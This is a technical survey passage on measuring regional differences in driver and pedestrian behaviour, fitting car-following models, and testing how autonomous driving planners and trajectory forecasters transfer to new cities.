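Much of the difference between two traffic recordings can come from the type of road. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) compares five widely used datasets. Average headways were longer in the three that the study classes as interrupted traffic (NGSIM, Waymo and Lyft) than in the two from freeways (highD and exiD). The study also compared whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. The closest pair was highD and exiD, which were recorded at different locations on German motorways. These results show that comparing a freeway dataset from one country with a city dataset from another will mostly measure the difference between the roads. They don't show that countries are alike, because highD and exiD are both from Germany.

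With enough data, an analyst can hold factors such as road type and vehicle class fixed. In *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, Beale and Ali (2025) used more than 34 million miles of driving by over 3,400 Americans to break down speed, speeding, lane keeping, following distance and headway by road type, vehicle class and driver demographic group. A team entering a new city will rarely have close to that much data.

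Some measures also depend on how the recording was made. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes driving culture in three countries partly by lane-change frequency, defined as the share of recorded trajectories that include a lane change. That share rises with the length of road in view. If drivers everywhere change lanes at random about once every two kilometres, 18% of trajectories will include a lane change when the camera covers 400 m, and 39% will when it covers a kilometre. An analyst can avoid this problem by counting lane changes per kilometre driven.

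### The Intelligent Driver Model

Separate statistics for gaps and braking do not add up to a driver who can react in a simulator. For that, researchers fit a model. A common choice for car-following is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. In its usual form, it gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

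Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ is how fast the driver is closing on it. The five parameters are the target speed $v_0$, the minimum gap $s_0$ when stationary, the headway $T$, the maximum acceleration $a$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$. The first fraction reduces acceleration near the target speed. The second reduces acceleration or causes braking as the actual gap shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$, which is larger at higher speeds and when the driver is catching up with the car ahead.

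In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues fitted the IDM to the nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh, Boston, Las Vegas and Singapore. For each city, they simulated the recorded scenes with every combination in a grid of parameter values and kept the combination whose simulated cars stayed closest to the recorded positions.

To see what the fitted values mean on the road, suppose a driver has settled behind another car at a constant speed. Acceleration and $\Delta v$ are then both zero, and the formula gives a steady gap of

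$$s=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}$$

The fitted target speed is 10 m/s in all four cities. At 8 m/s (about 18 mph), the denominator is therefore 0.768 and the gaps are as follows.

| City | Minimum gap $s_0$ (m) | Headway $T$ (s) | Acceleration $a$ (m/s²) | Braking $b$ (m/s²) | Steady gap at 8 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.9 |
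| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 18.9 |

Vasudevan and colleagues say that the fitted drivers in Boston and Las Vegas tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh and Singapore. This matches the minimum gaps but conflicts with the last column, where the Boston driver leaves more than twice as much room as the Pittsburgh one. Since the target speed is the same, we can compare them using $1+1.5v$ for Boston and $2+0.5v$ for Pittsburgh, which are equal at 1 m/s. The fitted Boston driver follows more closely only below that speed, which is slower than walking pace.

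Some direct evidence also supports the remark about tailgating. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the average distance between the recording car and the car ahead was smaller in Boston than in Pittsburgh. However, the fitted parameters describe the other cars in the scene, not the recording car, so the two results need not agree.

Aggressiveness has more than one measure in this model too. Vasudevan and colleagues call the Las Vegas drivers the least aggressive of the four, judging by acceleration and braking, although the table shows that they follow most closely. The fitted Las Vegas driver keeps a short gap at steady speed but, with a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s², starts slowing early when closing on a car ahead. At a speed of 8 m/s and a closing speed of 4 m/s, its desired gap is 23.5 m, compared with 19.0 m for Boston and 13.5 m for Pittsburgh. A planner that used steady gaps alone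 would expect Las Vegas drivers to brake later than they do.

### Different parameters can fit the same data

The minimum gap $s_0$ and the headway $T$ are separate parameters, but in steady traffic at speed $v$ a driver's behaviour depends only on the sum $s_0+vT$. At 8 m/s, this sum is 6 m both for a driver with a minimum gap of 2 m and a headway of 0.5 s and for a driver with a minimum gap of 4 m and a headway of 0.25 s. These two drivers look the same in a recording of cars all travelling at 8 m/s, although the second stops twice as far behind the next car at a red light. Telling them apart requires recordings at several speeds, including stops.

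*Identifiability of car-following dynamic* (2021) points out that a good fit does not guarantee unique parameters or show how robust the estimate would be on a different dataset. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) goes further, saying that if the recordings contain no driving on an open road, or no approaches to a slower car, the parameters for that situation are unobservable and analysts should not fit them. The target speed came out at 10 m/s in all four cities, which is also the default value in Vasudevan and colleagues' table. This may be because few of the recorded drivers had a clear road, although drivers in the four cities may really want the same speed.

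*Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to three recorded trajectories of individual drivers. When the researchers swapped the fitted parameters between trajectories, the errors stayed of the same order. They also found that a driver stopped at different distances in similar situations, so one set of parameters can only describe average behavior.

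When comparing two cities, it is therefore safer to compare the fitted models' behavior than their parameters. An analyst can calculate the gap each model leaves at several speeds and its braking when the car ahead slows, then check these against the trajectories. In the Boston case, measuring the gaps local drivers leave at around 8 m/s would show which of the two rankings is right.

### Variation within a city

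Vasudevan and colleagues also fitted the IDM to each short recording separately and grouped the results into clusters, regardless of city. They tried different numbers of clusters and kept 16, which gave their planner, AdaptiveDriver, the best score on the training recordings. On nuPlan's harder test set, the planner scored 78.87 out of 100 with the clusters and 78.02 with four city models. On the standard set, it scored 93.49 and 93.28, respectively.

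The clusters worked only slightly better than city labels. The benchmark also gives its simulated cars a fixed set of IDM values, so its scores are a weak test of how well either version describes real drivers. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that Boston drivers may tailgate in town and drive more cautiously on highways. If so, one person could belong to two clusters on the same trip, so the 16 clusters should not be read as 16 types of driver. The result is still useful to a team entering a new city, because it means that modeling one average driver per city is probably not enough. A planner tuned to that average could be wrong about both hurried and patient drivers.

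### Comparisons between countries

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares drivers at a roundabout in the United States with drivers at one in Germany. Its model assumes that drivers weigh their own speed, comfort and safety ("egoism"), leaving the other driver's plans undisturbed ("courtesy"), and making the other driver's response easy to predict ("confidence"). An algorithm estimates from each trajectory which of these dominates at each moment. Among drivers entering the roundabout, courtesy dominated 31.0% of the time in the United States and 14.4% in Germany, while confidence dominated 38.2% of the time in the United States and 50.6% in Germany. Drivers already on the roundabout behaved similarly in both countries.

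Both roundabouts had yield signs, so a difference in signs can't explain the result. But the study compared only one roundabout in each country, with 25 pairs of cars at one and 26 at the other, so differences in geometry, visibility or traffic could be mistaken for differences in culture. As a rough check, if each pair counts as a single yes-or-no observation (the percentages are actually shares of time), the gap in courtesy is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also analysed a second American roundabout, with stop signs and 168 pairs, where courtesy among entering drivers was 49%. The 18-point difference between the two American roundabouts is larger than the difference between the two countries.

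Virtual reality lets researchers test people from different places on the same road. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used data from 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo, who each crossed the same virtual street 60 times. The cars drove at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. When participants crossed alone without a zebra crossing, the median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both countries, but the lower quartile was 4.5 seconds in Germany and 5.5 in Japan. Japanese participants also waited longer, with a median of 12.7 seconds against 9.5, but walked slightly faster.

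The two groups also responded differently to other pedestrians. In trials where virtual pedestrians set off into a risky 4-second gap, the median gap that German participants accepted fell to 5.5 seconds, while the Japanese median stayed at 6.5. An analyst who compared only people crossing alone would miss this difference, and training a car only on data from such people would leave it out.

Since the street and traffic were the same, this result is better evidence of a shift in behavior than the roundabout study. However, nobody could be hit, and each country's volunteers were all in one city. Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which cars in the near lane come from the left, as in Germany, but in Japan they come from the right. If the Tokyo participants saw the same traffic, its unfamiliar direction could explain some of the longer waiting.

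Whether the difference affected a model's predictions depended on the task. In predicting the gaps that Japanese participants accepted, a neural network trained on German data had an average error of 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.04 seconds for one trained on Japanese data. But these errors are large, since half of the choices fall within a range of two or three seconds, so neither network had learned much that could fail to transfer between countries. The loss of accuracy was clearer for walking routes near a zebra crossing. Using information available before people stepped into the road, the German-trained network was off by an average of 0.95 m in Japan, compared with 0.67 m for the Japanese-trained one. For people who walked straight across without using the zebra crossing, the German-trained network's error was about twice as large, at 1.38 m compared with 0.68 m.

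Traffic density confounds wider comparisons. In *StylePredict*, Chandra, Bera and Manocha (2020) analysed vehicle trajectories from Pittsburgh, New Delhi, Beijing and Singapore. They concluded that drivers in New Delhi and Beijing are more likely to weave, overtake and change lanes suddenly, while those in Pittsburgh and Singapore are more likely to show their style through speed. They link the difference to denser traffic and a wider mix of vehicles, including two- and three-wheelers. If that fully explains the difference, a Pittsburgh driver in New Delhi would soon weave too, and the cities differ in how often crowded situations occur, which is covariate shift. Their measure of speeding also depends on traffic density, because it counts how quickly a vehicle comes near slower vehicles it has not met before.

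*Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey, covering signals such as lights, gestures and horns. It reports that two quick flashes of the lights can mean thanks or yielding in Hungary, but in Germany they mean that a driver intends to overtake or merge. A system that learned the Hungarian meaning could mistake a German driver's warning for an offer to yield. The review also reports that drivers on Chinese main roads commonly slow down to let side-road traffic in even when they have priority, which North American drivers seldom do. British drivers expect a vehicle joining a motorway from the slip road to speed up, while German drivers expect it to slow down.

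These claims vary in quality. The comparison of motorway merging comes from a published experiment, but much of the material on horns comes from blogs and travel articles. Dong and colleagues say that most studies use questionnaires or simulators, and that field data comparing cultures are lacking. The review is most useful as a list of things to check in a new country, but it cannot supply the yielding rate that a planner needs.

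### How people treat an automated car

The comparisons so far have been between groups of people dealing with one another. Developers of an automated car also need to know how people behave towards it, because people may treat it differently from a human driver on the same street.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied cut-ins, in which a driver moves from the next lane into the space ahead of another car. From 25,906 scenarios in Waymo's public motion dataset, they extracted 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 m when cutting in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m when cutting in front of a human-driven car.

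Drivers cutting in ahead of the Waymo were also going faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h against 37.7. To check whether speed explained the result, Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. Most of the difference remained, with a median gap of 7.51 m in front of the Waymo and 9.25 m in front of human drivers. At 50 km/h, those gaps last 0.54 and 0.67 seconds. However, gaps under 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo, making up 9.1% of cases compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers.

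Drivers may cut in close to a Waymo to exploit a car they expect to give way, or because they correctly judge that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and so need less room. Alhuraish and colleagues consider both explanations, but note that the Waymo's following gap could undermine either. The Waymo keeps a larger gap than human drivers do, which may create the space for close cut-ins. A driver who has just passed it can pull in early because there is plenty of empty road ahead to accelerate into. They also note that the human-driven cars in their study could be up to 75 m from the Waymo, in different traffic, and that the data come from a few American cities.

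The measurements also have problems. Alhuraish and colleagues define the speed difference as the cutting-in car's speed minus that of the car behind. The median in front of the Waymo was 6.9 km/h, so the gap was usually opening, yet they describe this as a higher closing speed. A driver pulling away needs less room, which may explain some of the two-metre difference. They also report a median minimum distance of 12.1 m during the manoeuvre, but by their definitions this cannot exceed the median at the moment of entry, which was 7.58 m. The comparison would still hold if the same error affects both groups of cars equally, but the absolute distances are doubtful.

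Evidence from other methods is mixed. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a supervised web experiment with 36 drivers. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style were more anxious around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones, and more likely to behave aggressively towards them. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, however, pedestrians said they would be more cautious in front of an automated vehicle in all but one scenario. Both studies rely on what people said or chose on a screen.

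Crash records don't show that closer driving has made rear-end crashes more common for Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human-driven cars. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and this is the more likely kind of crash after a bad cut-in. Drivers may still be accepting shorter gaps when they cut in front of Waymos, because the Waymos may brake in time to avoid a crash. The effects would then be harder braking and slower trips, which crash statistics don't count.

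To find out why people react to an automated car, researchers need to separate the effect of its looks from the effect of its driving style. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment that does this. Participants follow a lead car that either looks automated or does not, and drives like an automated car or like a person, in all four combinations. Removing the visible sensors would change people's behaviour if they responded mainly to the car's looks, but the planner would have to change if they responded to its driving style.

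### What this means for data gathered before deployment

Recordings of human traffic cannot show how people will react to an automated car, and even a small difference can matter. In the merging example, drivers were measured yielding to a human-driven car 92% of the time, which supports pushing in. If they yield to the automated car only 88% of the time, it should wait.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners add at least 2 m to their safety margin for cars in the next lane, and that simulators use separate cut-in distributions for automated vehicles. The larger margin could be partly self-defeating. If the Waymo's large following gap is what lets drivers cut in closely, a larger margin would give them more room to do it. Using separate distributions is sound in principle, but their numbers need checking first.

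A better approach is to measure reactions to the automated car directly during supervised testing, such as Waymo's testing in Pittsburgh with a safety driver. The company can send the same car along the same streets at the same times of day, sometimes with the software driving and sometimes with the safety driver in control. Because the road, the sensors and the car's appearance stay the same, any difference in how often others yield or cut in should come from the way the car drives. The logs need to be labeled by who was driving, because pooling them would hide this difference.

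Even this gives only a starting value, since people may still be learning how readily the cars give way. The company would have to repeat the measurement as the fleet grows and after any software update that changes this behavior.

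## Testing a trained driving system in a new place

A team can learn which of its system's assumptions are wrong in a new city by measuring how local drivers behave. To find out how much worse the system will drive there, the team has to run it, usually in simulation first. Teams normally start with zero-shot transfer, using the trained system in the new place with no further training.

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners this way. All five had respectable scores on nuPlan, whose recordings come from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The researchers converted drone recordings from San Francisco and four German cities (Sindelfingen, Stuttgart, Munich and Berlin) into 1,182 scenarios in nuPlan's format. Scores are out of 100. Replayed traffic repeats the recording whatever the tested car does, while reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver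 Model (IDM), so they brake for a car ahead.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan cities, replayed traffic | New cities, replayed traffic | New cities, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 |
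| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 |

The top four planners scored within about four points of one another in the nuPlan cities, but their scores ranged from 37 to 73 in the new ones. Diffusion Planner did worst in Munich, where its score of 21.5 was 76% below its nuPlan score. One explanation Canevaro and colleagues offer for CaRL's lead is that its training reward matches nuPlan's scoring, so some of the lead may come from training on the same criteria used in the test.

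German drivers don't explain all of this. Diffusion Planner scored lower in San Francisco (36.8) than in Sindelfingen (49.2), although CaRL and PDM-Closed did best in San Francisco. The new scenarios also have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's, and some take place in car parks and pedestrian areas. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the effects of road layout, crowding and regional driving norms to future work.

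### Holding out whole cities

If a team splits its recordings at random, the test set will contain many of the same junctions as the training set, and sometimes the same traffic jam. A network can then score well by memorising that cars in a certain lane turn left. The team should instead set aside whole cities for testing before training starts. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) describes a strict version of this in the driving simulator CARLA, with two towns for training and two for the final test. The test towns are not used for training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of new data), or choosing which saved version of the network to use.

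When a system contains several networks, it is easy to miss that some of them have already seen the test locations. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) used only one CARLA town to train the component that produces driving commands. The networks that feed it had already been trained on every town, including the test towns, so the results show transfer to new towns only for the driving component.

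Other drivers may behave the same way in a new simulated town. If CARLA's built-in traffic software controls their cars in every town, moving the system between towns tests it on new roads but provides little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar driving behavior.

### Choosing the measures

The basic measure for forecasts of other road users is displacement error, the distance between their predicted and actual positions. Researchers either average it over the whole forecast or measure it only at the end. Most forecasting models output several possible paths, commonly six, and the usual score counts only the one closest to the actual path. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the closest path ends more than 2 m from the road user's actual position.

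Measuring error only on the predicted path closest to the car's actual path can hide a change in how drivers behave. Suppose that at a green light in Pittsburgh, a model assigns a 95% probability that the car opposite will wait and 5% that it will turn at once. If the car turns at once along the predicted path, the displacement error is zero, even though a planner relying on those probabilities would have pulled out in front of it. Brier-minFDE, a variant of the metric, adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the closest path, so it would add 0.90 in this case.

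For the driving itself, teams should report collisions and progress separately. On long routes in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, one system completed 12.7% of the route on average and earned a combined score of 5.98, largely by standing still. Another completed 85.4% but hit so many vehicles and ran so many red lights that it scored 2.96. Neither is fit to drive, but the one that barely moved scored higher. In the *Shift & Drift* scenarios with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed and CaRL both avoided at-fault collisions 89% of the time, but PDM-Closed covered about 50% of the human driver's distance, while CaRL covered 83%.

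Displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, is a poor substitute for collision rate. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, a network that plans from camera images, trained only on data from Boston. Its displacement error was 0.61 m in Boston, 1.06 m in Singapore's One-North district and 1.08 m in Queenstown. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, but 0.45% in One-North and 0.10% in Queenstown, even though displacement error was almost the same in the two Singapore districts.

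The scoring rules can also contain assumptions about how people drive. When Canevaro and colleagues scored human drivers' recorded paths under nuPlan's default rules, the humans got about 65, mostly because the rules counted safe manoeuvres in crowded streets as violations. The researchers loosened several limits, for example by cutting the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds, and the human score rose to about 90. So the planners' losses in the table came under more lenient rules than their original scores. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) similarly warns against comparing its realism scores between cities. A team should always score local human drivers under the same rules to see what a competent driver gets.

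### Why a good open-loop score can hide failure

Open-loop testing compares a system's outputs with a recording of a human driver. In closed-loop testing, the system controls the car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error it cannot recover from. In an open-loop test, every decision starts from the human's recorded path, so 99.9% of the system's decisions look right. In a 15-second closed-loop test, about 14% of drives would include an unrecoverable error.

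If the system plans to push into a gap, an open-loop test measures only how close that plan is to what the human did. It doesn't show whether the driver behind would brake. Open-loop tests can also penalize safe and legal decisions. A car that waits at a Pittsburgh light gets a large displacement error if the local driver turned left at once.

Results on the nuPlan benchmark show both problems. According to *Towards learning-based planning*, an imitation-trained planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 out of 1 in open-loop tests but 0.67 in closed-loop tests with reactive traffic. A simple planner that follows its lane using the IDM scored 0.30 in the open-loop tests and 0.76 in the closed-loop ones, though it may have had an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic used much the same formula. Newer work finds the same gap. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that near-human open-loop scores only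 weakly reflect closed-loop driving, and *LoRD*, which studies how to adapt driving software to new domains, found that earlier adaptation methods performed significantly differently in the two kinds of test.

nuPlan's own cross-city experiment shows what this means for a move. The researchers trained UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas and tested it in all four cities.

| City | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
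|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

All three tests rank the cities in the same order, so an open-loop test is a reasonable way to find the hardest city with little compute. It is much less reliable for estimating how much performance will drop. When UrbanDriver moved to Boston, its open-loop score fell 37%, but its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell only 12%. The closed-loop drop is smaller partly because the system already drove badly where it was trained.

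### What controls the other cars

In a closed-loop test, the method used to control the other cars can change the result more than the choice of planner. In the new cities of *Shift & Drift*, PLUTO scored 36.7 with replayed traffic and 63.0 with reactive cars, which moved it from fourth place to second. The roads, sensors and scoring rules were the same in both tests. In the nuPlan cities, the same switch changed PLUTO's score by less than one point, so a team that compared the two kinds of traffic only there would have missed the effect.

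Replayed traffic is a common source of error because it cannot react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, a replayed car may drive straight into it. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the human pushed into a gap and the driver behind made room, the replayed driver will make room for the tested car every time, however badly it merges. Recordings made from a car also leave out people who were hidden from that car's sensors, so a planner that takes a different path may drive through a space that was occupied but looks empty in the recording. Drone recordings largely avoid this problem.

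IDM cars react only by speeding up or slowing down along the centre of their lane. nuPlan still replays pedestrians and cyclists, even in its reactive tests. When Canevaro and colleagues ran human drivers' recorded paths among IDM cars, the paths avoided at-fault collisions in only 78% of scenarios, compared with 100% in replay. The drivers had chosen those paths around real cars, which moved differently from the IDM cars.

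A third option is to have a trained network control the traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes one called SMART, which predicts each road user's next movement from its recent motion, the motion of others and the road layout. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) tested 14 planners with SMART traffic and found that nearly all of them scored lower than with IDM traffic, although many did better in lane changes and turns. The SMART model was trained on nuPlan recordings, so on a map of Munich its simulated drivers would behave like drivers in nuPlan's four cities. To test a system in a new city, the team has to train the traffic model on recordings from that city.

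### Comparing forecasts across datasets

Researchers have tested forecasting models more widely than planners, because they can test a forecast using only recorded driving. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo's motion data, and then did the reverse. They first converted both datasets to the same format, with five seconds of history and a 4.1-second forecast. Waymo supplied about 472,000 training samples and Argoverse 2 about 200,000, so they expected the Waymo-trained models to transfer better.

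Moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 seemed to increase prediction error more than moving the other way. EP-Q, a small model that describes paths with polynomials, had an average error of 1.161 m on Argoverse 2 after training there, and its error was 0.022 m lower when tested on Waymo. After training on Waymo, its error was 0.821 m on Waymo and 0.643 m (78%) higher on Argoverse 2. QCNet, a larger model, was also trained on Waymo. The average error of the closest of its six predicted paths doubled, from 0.344 m on Waymo to 0.695 m on Argoverse 2.

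However, these increases compare errors on two different test sets, and EP-Q makes larger errors on Argoverse 2 even when trained on it. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training data. Adding the reported increases to the home errors gives the following results for EP-Q.

| Test set | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Waymo | Extra error from training elsewhere |
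|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 m | 1.464 m | 26% |
| Waymo | 1.139 m | 0.821 m | 39% |

By this measure, the models trained on Waymo transferred better. The same holds for the third model, Forecast-MAE. Its error rose by nearly the same amount in both directions, although its error when trained and tested on the same dataset was 0.1 m higher for Argoverse 2. The Waymo-trained models still transferred poorly, but there is only weak evidence that the larger dataset prepared them worse.

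Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result, neither involving driving habits. Lengthening Waymo's history from 1.1 to 5 seconds may have moved the difficult manoeuvres into the model's input, which would make forecasting easier. Waymo's recordings also contain less noise. A team that attributed the whole 78% increase to unfamiliar drivers could therefore spend months collecting local driving data to fix a problem caused by data formatting.

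The fixed-test-set comparison also fits earlier results from *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework that puts several driving datasets into a common format. Feng and colleagues trained the MTR model on one dataset at a time and measured its error as Brier-minFDE. On Argoverse 2, the error was 2.08 after training there, 3.63 after training on Waymo and 4.50 after training on nuScenes, a smaller dataset. Two other models also transferred best from Waymo. Waymo's size was not the only reason, because the order stayed the same when Feng and colleagues trained one of the models on 30,000 samples from each dataset. Waymo has about twice the proportion of turns found in the other two datasets, and fewer easy cases.

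Feng and colleagues also compared three cities within a single dataset, nuPlan, which removes most differences in sensors and labelling. They used 10,000 samples per city and a model called AutoBot.

| Trained on | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. The Pittsburgh left could explain this, and the Pittsburgh model's fairly good results in Boston fit that explanation. These averages can't confirm it, because they cover every kind of manoeuvre and the cities' streets also differ. To test it, researchers would need to report the error separately for cars turning left just after a light turns green.

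### Tests that change only the other agents

In a simulator, researchers can keep the road fixed and change the drivers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, trained a car to turn right into dense traffic at a T-junction. Half of the simulated drivers were conservative and would yield to the car, and half were aggressive and ignored it. The only advance clue to a driver's type was how much they closed the gap to the vehicle in front. Conservative drivers reduced it to between 50% and 80% of its original size and aggressive drivers to between 40% and 70%, so the ranges overlapped heavily.

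Ma and colleagues then changed the share of conservative drivers without retraining. As that share fell, a policy that explicitly estimated each driver's type had a growing advantage. If a policy can tell which drivers are aggressive, a city with more of them only presents a familiar situation more often. A follow-up, *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023), raised the share of aggressive drivers from 50% in training to 70% or 90% in testing, and estimating driver type again helped. The gain came partly from spotting the few conservative drivers, because the car could go when one approached.

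Ma and colleagues report success in this test relative to the average of all the methods at each setting. This makes the methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much the change in drivers lowered the success rate, which is the figure a team most needs. Even with the original mix of drivers, the best policy completed only about 30% of turns, mostly because dense traffic kept it waiting.

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) tested a sharper change, using a car that had learned to cross a junction by copying demonstrations in which both drivers tried to avoid each other. In one test, the other driver ignored the car. In another, the other driver behaved as before but the car started from unfamiliar positions. This separated the effect of a change in the other driver's behaviour from that of covariate shift. Its method adds a training penalty that encourages the car to return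 to situations like those in the demonstrations. Over 100 trials per setting, the method had a lower average cost than ordinary behaviour cloning in both tests. The cost combined progress towards the goal with distance from the other car.

Mehta and colleagues' version also penalises the policy for depending strongly on the other car's position. They acknowledge that this penalty can conflict with doing the task well, and it seems risky when the other driver will not stop. The simulation was also very simple, with two cars treated as moving points.

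The tested agent can also be a pedestrian. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained a simulated pedestrian in a CARLA town where they had set drivers not to yield to pedestrians. On a new map with similar traffic, its success rate hardly changed (from 82.3% to 82.1%), but collisions rose from 7.5% to 9.5% of attempts. The pedestrian also gave up less often, which offset the extra collisions in the success rate.

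They then moved the pedestrian to a setting where drivers yielded much more. It had few collisions there even before retraining. After further training in the new setting, it hesitated less, ran and stepped back less often, and walked across more smoothly. A test that counted only collisions would miss its earlier caution, which resembles that of the over-cautious car in the merging example. However, traffic in the new setting was also slower and sparser, so the results don't show how much of the change came from drivers yielding more.

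### A two-by-two test

A team can measure how much of a performance drop comes from other drivers' behavior by varying roads and drivers separately. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) varies conditions this way for camera-based driving, changing up to three at once in closed-loop tests. Moving from rural to urban scenes and from day to night each lowered performance by about 31%, while moderate rain lowered it by about 7%. The drop from combined changes was not the sum of the separate drops. The "agents" condition replaced cars with animals, so it did not test driver behavior, but the same method would work for that too.

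The simplest version has four tests, one for each combination of old or new roads with old or new drivers. The numbers below are invented and show the share of encounters that a car completes without a collision, an emergency stop or a long stall.

| | Old drivers | New drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Old roads | 96% | 88% |
| New roads | 90% | 74% |

Performance drops by 22 percentage points when both the drivers and the roads change. It drops by 8 points when only the drivers change and by 6 when only the roads change, so the other 8 points appear only when both change. The new drivers therefore lower performance by 8 points on the old roads and by 16 on the new ones. That could happen if the new streets are narrow and give the car less room to recover when someone refuses to yield. The 16-point drop matters more to a team entering the city, since the car will drive on the new roads.

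Some of that loss may occur because the new drivers are harder to deal with, even for a system trained among them. To check, the team can train a second copy of the system among the new drivers on the old roads. If that copy completes 93% of encounters there, 5 of the 8 points came from training with the original drivers, and better training could recover them. The other 3 came from the new drivers being more difficult.

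Everything else should stay the same in all four tests, including the number of cars, their starting positions, the simulated sensor errors and the scoring rules. The simulated drivers can use parameters fitted to recordings from each city, as long as the model can represent the habit being tested. The IDM has no rule for turning left across traffic, so replacing Boston's IDM values with Pittsburgh's would never produce a Pittsburgh left. The test would then wrongly suggest that Pittsburgh drivers cause the system little trouble.

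The other common error is to compare rates using too few conflicts. With the invented numbers above, the team would need roughly 180 encounters in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point worsening from new drivers on old roads, using the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the extra 8 points from the combination would take about 520 per test. Collisions are much rarer, so distinguishing one per thousand encounters from two per thousand would take about 23,500 encounters in each test.

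*Shift & Drift* has 101 scenarios from Berlin, so if a planner crashed in 11% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. That margin assumes the scenarios are independent, but the researchers cut their recordings into overlapping 18-second windows and could use several cars from one window as separate scenarios. The same traffic at one junction might therefore be counted many times, which would make the true margin wider.

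A team can learn more from a limited number of runs by using the same starting positions and random seeds in matched tests, as Mallak and Maalouf did, and comparing the results pair by pair. It can also count hard braking and near misses, which are much more common than collisions. The team needs to check the thresholds for both against local human drivers, because a gap that counts as a near miss in Las Vegas may be ordinary in Munich.

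## Adapting a driving system with local data

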